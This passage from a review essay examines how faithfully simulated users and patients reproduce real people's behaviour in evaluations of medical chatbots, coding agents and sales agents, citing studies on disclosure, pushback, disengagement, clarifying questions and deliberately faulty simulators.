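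The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, they focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, they began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the user gave more details. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other. A more realistic simulated patient would help expose some of these errors, since small differences in wording can change the advice.

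The second loss occurs when people choose among the models' suggestions, and is unrelated to how they answer questions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Two users seemed to trust the model because they thought of it as human-like, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

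Making a simulated patient disclose information as people do could therefore close only part of the gap. The simulated patient also made the final decision, and GPT-4o has considerable medical knowledge even when prompted to act as if it doesn't. Given the scenarios directly, it chose the right level of care in 64.7% of cases. Bean and colleagues don't report separately where the simulated patients lost information. To separate the two effects, researchers could show people the simulated patients' conversations and let them make the final decision.

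The result also doesn't test a strict closed-world rule. The prompt forbade new symptoms, but it didn't instruct the simulated patient to wait until the model asked for a fact, and it included no set reply for questions the scenario didn't answer. A simulated patient could volunteer the whole case in its first message. A stricter one might have given less information and scored closer to people, or might have refused to answer questions a person would have answered with a guess.

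All the participants worked from written scenarios, so they didn't feel any pain or fear and could reread symptoms that real patients have to notice and describe themselves. The models date from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions or explain their advice more clearly. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but doubt that they will necessarily do better when people use them.

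The format of a test can affect the results as much as the model does. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, dispute another study's finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That study made the chatbot choose from four lettered answers and kept it from asking clarifying questions, which is not how people use it.

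### Trials with real patients

Newer trials use people with real complaints instead of written scenarios. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with Google's medical system AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The developers had adapted AMIE partly through conversations with simulated patients. AMIE leads the conversation, asks about the patient's history and summarises the information it has gathered so that the patient can correct it.

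Eight weeks later, doctors established the final diagnoses of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE had listed the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, among its first seven suggestions in 88 cases (90%) and had put it first in 55 (56%). So real patients can give an agent enough information for it to be useful, at least when it questions them systematically. But a doctor saw these patients afterwards, so they didn't have to choose among the suggestions themselves, as Bean's participants did. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, and a doctor watched every conversation.

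Patients rated AMIE's conversations lower than actors had in earlier studies, and the difference was most consistent for trust. Fewer than half thought that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Neither actors nor language models playing patients have private information at stake.

In two further conversations, the patient wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their chart. One concern was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, and the researchers excluded both under the study's rules. A simulated patient built from either chart would have matched the record exactly but talked about the wrong problem.

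Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises research by Cotte and colleagues on an AI symptom checker that reduced patients' uncertainty and led them to use healthcare more appropriately. Bean's negative result may therefore not apply to every symptom-assessment tool.

In the largest of these trials, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also used simulated patients during development. They refined a chatbot called PreA with 300 virtual patients, some of whom imitated people who struggle with medical information, then randomised 2,069 patients and carers at two hospitals in western China. Those who used PreA on their own before seeing a specialist had shorter consultations than those who didn't (3.14 minutes against 4.41)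 and found it easier to communicate with the doctor. The trial didn't measure whether patients made better decisions.

Before the trial, Tao and colleagues had used another 300 virtual patients to choose between two versions of PreA. The version they chose scored 4.56 out of 5 for history-taking, while the other, which had additional training on recordings of local consultations, scored 3.86. Only the chosen version was used in the trial, so nobody knows whether real patients would have ranked the two versions the same way.

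## Comparisons with logged conversations of real users

The participants who took the simulated user's place all worked from tasks someone else had written, while people in chatbot or coding assistant logs brought their own problems. These users may not know the answer to the agent's question, may not have decided what they want, and can leave at any time.

A log, however, contains no replies to a different agent. If a programmer complained that the original coding agent committed a change (saved it to the project's history) too early, that complaint would make no sense as a reply to a new agent that waits. Some researchers therefore use the log to build a simulated user that can talk to new agents. Others cut a conversation off just before a real user's message, have a model write that message, and compare it with the real one. This comparison is fairer, but it tests only one message at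 a time and only in conversations with the original agent.

### Replaying coding sessions

In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned 109 of 11,260 recorded coding sessions into tests. They kept only sessions with a clear goal, a checkable outcome and software they could restore to its starting state, which leaves out most users with vague aims. The agent being tested receives the real user's opening request. A model plays the user, working from the real user's later messages and the circumstances that should trigger each one. After every agent turn, this model reads a summary of the agent's work and either sends a message or lets the agent continue.

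Four annotators compared pairs of transcripts, one with the real programmer and one with the simulated user, and picked the one they thought was real. They picked the simulated user in 46% of 312 judgments. The 95% interval (40.5% to 51.6%) includes the 50% expected from guessing, so they could not reliably tell the two apart. But the model simulating the user had the programmer's words to work from, so the result shows that the conversations looked plausible, not that the programmer would have sent those messages to the new agent.

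Wu and colleagues also checked how completely the simulated user conveyed the original requests. By their weighted measure, it conveyed between 71% and 74% of them, with little difference among the seven agents.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) examined what this simulated user did when a new agent departed from the recorded conversation. Often no stored message fitted, and the simulated user mostly accepted what the agent had done or told it to carry on. In 96.1% of 178 replays, it let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in. This may sometimes have been right, since half of the replays used an agent instructed to avoid the actions the real user had objected to. But under the same labelling method, the researchers' own simulated user was passive in this way in only 5.6% of replays.

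That simulated user works from intents instead of stored messages. A language model reads the session and lists each outcome the programmer wanted, the criteria for accepting it, and the conditions that led the programmer to raise or drop it. One intent might be to fix a bug, with the criterion that the agent must not skip the failing test. During a replay, the simulator tracks the state of each intent, much as ARGUS tracks its stack of tasks. It compares the agent's latest work with the criteria and conditions, updates the states, and writes the next message in the original user's style. For example, if the programmer objected to an early commit in the original session, the simulator objects only if the new agent also commits early.

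Kim and colleagues compared four simulated users on 89 recorded sessions, 65 of them from SWE-Together, in three tests:

- In the replication test, the simulated user wrote a reply at each point where the real user had replied, and a language model rated how similar the two were in content and style.
- The robustness test repeated this after a model had paraphrased the sessions and merged some of the user's messages.
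- For adaptation, one agent had instructions to repeat the actions the real user had objected to, and another had instructions to avoid them. A good simulated user should make the second agent score higher.

The score in the adaptation test combines success with the effort required of the user:

score = s · (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

Here s is the share of the session's goals that the agent met, and n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. If an agent meets 80% of the goals but the simulated user sends five messages where the real user sent three, the agent scores 0.8 × 4/6, or 0.53.

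| Simulated user | Replication (0–100) | Robustness (0–100) | Win rate of the agent that avoids the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-WhatIf | 49.1 | 45.1 | 66.3% |
| SWE-Together | 45.9 | 44.7 | 55.6% |
| SWE-Interact, a terse colleague who reveals one requirement at a time | 33.2 | 33.1 | 50.6% |
| A model with only the list of intents and criteria | 25.6 | 25.2 | 55.1% |

Only SWE-WhatIf's win rate was reliably above 50%. A passive user doesn't correct an agent that repeats a mistake, so the mistake adds no messages and hardly counts against the agent. In the replication test, SWE-WhatIf scored slightly higher than SWE-Together, even though SWE-Together's prompt contained the real user's later messages. However, in 52.2% of its replays, SWE-WhatIf asked for work that the real user had never requested, such as another review of the changes.

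A log doesn't show what a programmer would have written to a different agent, but the programmer can give an opinion. Kim and colleagues had 16 people read short replays of their own sessions in which simulated versions of them replied to three new agents. The participants thought 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them and 38% partly did, and they rejected the other 13%. Three participants complained that their simulated selves kept insisting on something they would have let go.

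The researchers also ranked five models as coding agents and compared their ranking with one from Agent Arena, which uses real users' sessions. The two rankings agreed on the order of nine of the ten pairs of models. SWE-Together's published ranking agreed with Agent Arena's on eight, and a difference of one pair is only weak evidence that SWE-WhatIf ranks agents better. The choice of users in the test made a larger difference. GPT-6 Sol came first on the 35 tasks in which no request depended on events during the session, and fourth on the 23 tasks in which some did.

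SWE-WhatIf also has a version of the out-of-record problem. If a new agent fills the code with comments and the real user never reacted to comments in the recording, the simulated user ignores them, even though the real user might have hated them.

### Records written with hindsight

When researchers write a record from a finished conversation, they combine what the user worked out over many turns into one list. The simulated user then starts with knowledge the real user had only at the end.

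*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from sessions logged by Arena, a company that ranks AI models using people's reactions to them. A user building a voice assistant asked for a female voice, accepted a Colombian one, had trouble with it and later asked for a Mexican voice and faster speech. The simulated user, whose profile was drawn from the whole session, asked for the Mexican voice and faster speech as soon as the subject came up, so the new agent never had to deal with the change of mind.

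A record made this way can also attribute the old agent's ideas to the user. In another session, the user asked for accurate speech models that would run on an ordinary processor. The agent chose two specific products, and the model that wrote the profile listed them among the user's requirements. A new agent that chose different but equally good models could then appear to have ignored an instruction.

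Gul and colleagues measured how early users reveal what they want by dividing the goal of each WildChat conversation into pieces and recording when each piece appeared. In conversations of up to six turns, real users conveyed 56% of the goal in their first message. Prompted models playing the user conveyed 70–77%, so the assistant had only about half to two thirds as much left to find out. The team's trained simulator, UserLM-2.0, came closest to real users.

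The prompted models were also much wordier, typically using 77 to 190 words for each piece of the goal, compared with 34 for people and 59 for UserLM-2.0. Some repetition is realistic, since people brought up 39% of the pieces more than once, but the prompted models did so for 42% to 65%.

These figures may not apply to customer service tests, in which the prompt usually tells the simulated user to wait for questions. They also can't show why people left out 44% of the goal at first. Some may have held details back, while others may not have thought of them until they saw the assistant's first answer. A simulated user that waits for questions reproduces only the holding back, because its whole goal is set before the conversation starts.

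The real conversations in the logs met the full set of criteria only 80.2% of the time, which provides a ceiling for UserLM-2.0's overall result of 46.2%. For goals with seven pieces, UserLM-2.0's rate fell to 12.6%, while the rate for real conversations stayed at about 82%.

Part of the gap between simulated and real users comes from the description of the user rather than the model playing the user. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had a small model describe the user in each of 700 conversations, most of them real. Another model played the user from that description, and a judge scored how closely its behaviour matched the original from 1 to 10. The first descriptions scored 3.41 on average. Models then compared the original conversations with simulated ones and explained what the descriptions had missed. One round of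 rewriting raised the score to 4.93, and ten rounds raised it to 6.10, with the same model playing the user throughout. The rewriting model saw the original conversation each time, so the later descriptions may partly spell out what the user did in it.

### Objecting and losing interest

A record can give a customer's budget, but it usually doesn't specify what the customer does when the agent contradicts them or when they stop caring about the purchase. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) studied the first case using WildChat conversations where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. GPT-6 Luna generated the user's next message from each conversation up to that point. Another model judged whether the real and simulated messages pushed back, for instance by disputing what the assistant had said.

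Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The simulated user pushed back after 27.1% of both. Huang measures the difference with what the paper calls the stance gap:

D = (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 percentage points

A negative value means that the simulated user's reaction depends less on whether the assistant agrees with it. The size of the gap depends on what counts as pushback. After 21.2% of challenges, the simulated user replied that the assistant had misread its request, often starting with words like "I meant". If all these replies count as pushback, the gap disappears. Huang estimates that about half of them were actually insistence, which would put the gap between −8 and −5 points.

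A clearer difference appeared when a language model judged whether the assistant's position was correct.

| What the assistant did | Real users who pushed back | Simulated users who pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Made a challenge judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Made a challenge judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed a position judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed a position judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

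In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, but the simulated user, which was supposed to be playing that person, explained why the claim was wrong. The simulated searchers and pupils described earlier also knew too much. If the same happens in customer service, simulated users will catch more of the agent's factual errors than real customers do, and the agent will score too high.

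GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 came closer to the real difference in how often users push back after challenges and after endorsements, but they pushed back far more often overall, up to 50% of the time after a challenge. Showing GPT-6 Luna examples of real replies brought its overall rate closer to people's but didn't make it respond to disagreement as people do. All the labels came from language models, and Huang selected unusually explicit challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, real users pushed back only 8–10% of the time.

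Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied people losing interest, using conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service whose AI sales agent writes to parents looking for a partner for their adult child. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a payment. Many of the parents decided not to continue, an option that a τ-bench participant told to return an air purifier doesn't have.

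Chen stopped 374 of the conversations at up to three points each and had Claude write the parent's next message from the parent's profile and the conversation so far. A second model rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages scored 0.09 higher than the real ones for parents who eventually paid, and 0.40 higher for those who didn't. Among the non-buyers, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones, and 21.9% of the real messages seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones. In one case, the simulated parent asked "How much?" where the real parent had written "Busy".

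Chen then told the simulated parent that it could be uninterested, impatient or evasive. In a sample of 200 conversations, its messages now scored 0.10 too high for non-buyers and 0.19 too low for buyers. The gap between the groups hardly changed, so Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

But a gap between the groups would appear even with a perfect simulator. Suppose that at one point in the conversation, half of all customers reply "Busy", and 20% of them later buy, while the other half ask the price, and 60% of them later buy. A perfect simulated customer would also say "Busy" half the time. Among the real customers, however, 67% of the non-buyers and 25% of the buyers said it. The simulated customer would therefore seem too keen compared with the non-buyers and too reluctant compared with the buyers, only because it has no information about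 who will later buy.

Chen found this pattern after adding the instruction. If we weight the two groups by their true shares of customers, the average error is about 0.31 without the instruction and 0.02 with it. The original simulated parent was clearly too interested, but the instruction may have corrected more of the problem than Chen concludes.

The same objection doesn't apply to Chen's comparison of how parents responded to sales pressure, because it didn't separate buyers from non-buyers. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real messages seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the shares were almost equal, at 3.5% and 4.7%. A developer who trained a sales agent with the original simulated parent would therefore reward it for pitching too often.

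### How people answer clarifying questions in search

Real people can also ignore a question without leaving. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) used logs of 74.6 million occasions when Microsoft's Bing search engine showed a clarifying question above the results, with up to five answers to click. The survey *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that searchers could skip the question and go straight to the results, and that more specific questions were more likely to engage them. In online forums, some clarifying questions are answered by someone other than the original poster, and some get no answer. In most benchmarks, the simulated user replies every time.

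Click logs don't show whether a question helped. Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, a large user study with questions of different quality. Low-quality and even middling questions harmed searchers, who might have done better without any. Whether people engaged with the questions also depended on how good the search results were and how hard the task seemed. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) likewise warns that badly timed or unsuitable questions can frustrate users. With a typical simulated user, a poor question uses up one of the agent's turns and gets an "I don't know", but the user is just as willing to answer the next one.

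People often give wrong answers without hesitating. In the version of the 2020 product study in which 17.3% of answers were wrong, 98% of participants said the questions were easy. Zou and colleagues also found that the median response time was 4.7 seconds for correct answers, 5.1 for wrong ones and 8.2 for "not sure", so an agent could hardly have used speed to tell wrong answers from correct ones. A simulated user that says "I don't know" whenever its record has a gap imitates the people who were unsure, but not the larger group who were confidently wrong.

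The experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggested that people may also check a recommendation less carefully after answering questions. Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and wrote fewer follow-up requests. They were also more likely to accept a recommendation that broke a requirement if a question had covered that part of the decision. For example, someone who has just said who should install a smart lock might not notice that the recommended installer can't come within the required week. There is no obvious reason why answering a question would make a model's check of the result against its record less thorough.

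### Ten deliberate faults

A simulated user can differ from people in many ways, so a good score may only mean that the test measured the wrong ones. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested this on logged sessions in which people and agents had made things such as web apps, games and designs. They built a simulated user from each session and then deliberately made it worse in ten ways.

| Fault | What the spoiled simulated user does |
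|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses one agent's errors and praises it more warmly |
| Lasting distrust | Treats the real user's annoyance with the original agent as a permanent trait |
| Approval of broken work | Accepts results with errors or missing parts |
| Early stopping | Ends after about half as many messages as the real user sent |
| Front-loading | States every requirement in its first two messages |
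| Altered goal | Pursues a plausible but different product |
| Missing constraints | Loses the hard requirements, except those in the opening request |
| Changed persona | Writes in a contrasting style |
| Co-debugging | Diagnoses technical faults and proposes fixes |
| Changed language | Switches language after the opening request |

The researchers replayed sessions with and without each fault, using the same agent. A set of evaluation measures caught a fault if at least one measure gave the simulated user with that fault a reliably lower score. Among measures from two earlier projects, those from SimulatorArena caught six faults and those from VISTA caught five. The SWE-Together measures also caught six. None of the three sets caught favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index was also little better than chance at detecting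 it. Combined scores from the earlier measures were even higher for the simulated user that approved broken work.

Zhou and colleagues then built their own set of measures, which detected all ten faults, though the same team had chosen the faults, which gave the set an advantage. Detecting a fault also meant finding a difference across many sessions rather than recognising a single bad conversation. At a threshold strict enough to reject 95% of the spoiled conversations, even their best measure rejected about 90% of the unspoiled simulated ones.

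Their new measures test whether the simulated user's reactions rank nine agents in the same order as real users' reactions do. They also test whether simulated users as a group behave like real ones, for example in how often they report a bug or ask a question, and whether each simulated user keeps the goal, requirements and persona of the person it represents. The researchers compared six simulated users on 351 real sessions with 348 people in 23 languages.

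| Simulated user | Ranking of agents | Group behaviour | Individual fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' method, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Zhou and colleagues' method, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Zhou and colleagues' method, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

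None of the simulated users was best on all three levels. SimulatorArena's ranked about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users did, compared with 26 for the Claude Sonnet 5 version, but it was less faithful both to the group and to individuals. The Terra version kept closest to individuals' goals and requirements, but its messages contained code 3.46 times as often as real users' messages. In one session, a real user complained in plain language that a game overlay wasn't updating, while the simulated user told the agent which function calls to fix.

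Individual fidelity scores depend on a judgment about what the person would have done with another agent. In one session, a beginner asked for help starting a YouTube channel and settled on alternate history as its topic. The simulated user chose internet mysteries instead. VISTA and SWE-Together gave it the maximum score for keeping to the goal, while the new measure recorded a major departure. But the original agent seems to have suggested the topic, since the real user said "I like that idea". The same person might have chosen another topic if the agent had made different suggestions.

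The ranking also has a weakness, because an agent gains a point whenever a user ends the session, even if the user gave up in disgust. The agent also gains a point each time a user accepts its work, and loses one for each correction or rejection.

Acceptance is informative only if the simulated user looks at what it accepts. In another YouTube session, the user had asked for a logo and a banner, and the simulated user called two agents' results "perfect". One agent had delivered two image files, but the other had delivered only written prompts to paste into a different image generator, and its workspace was empty.
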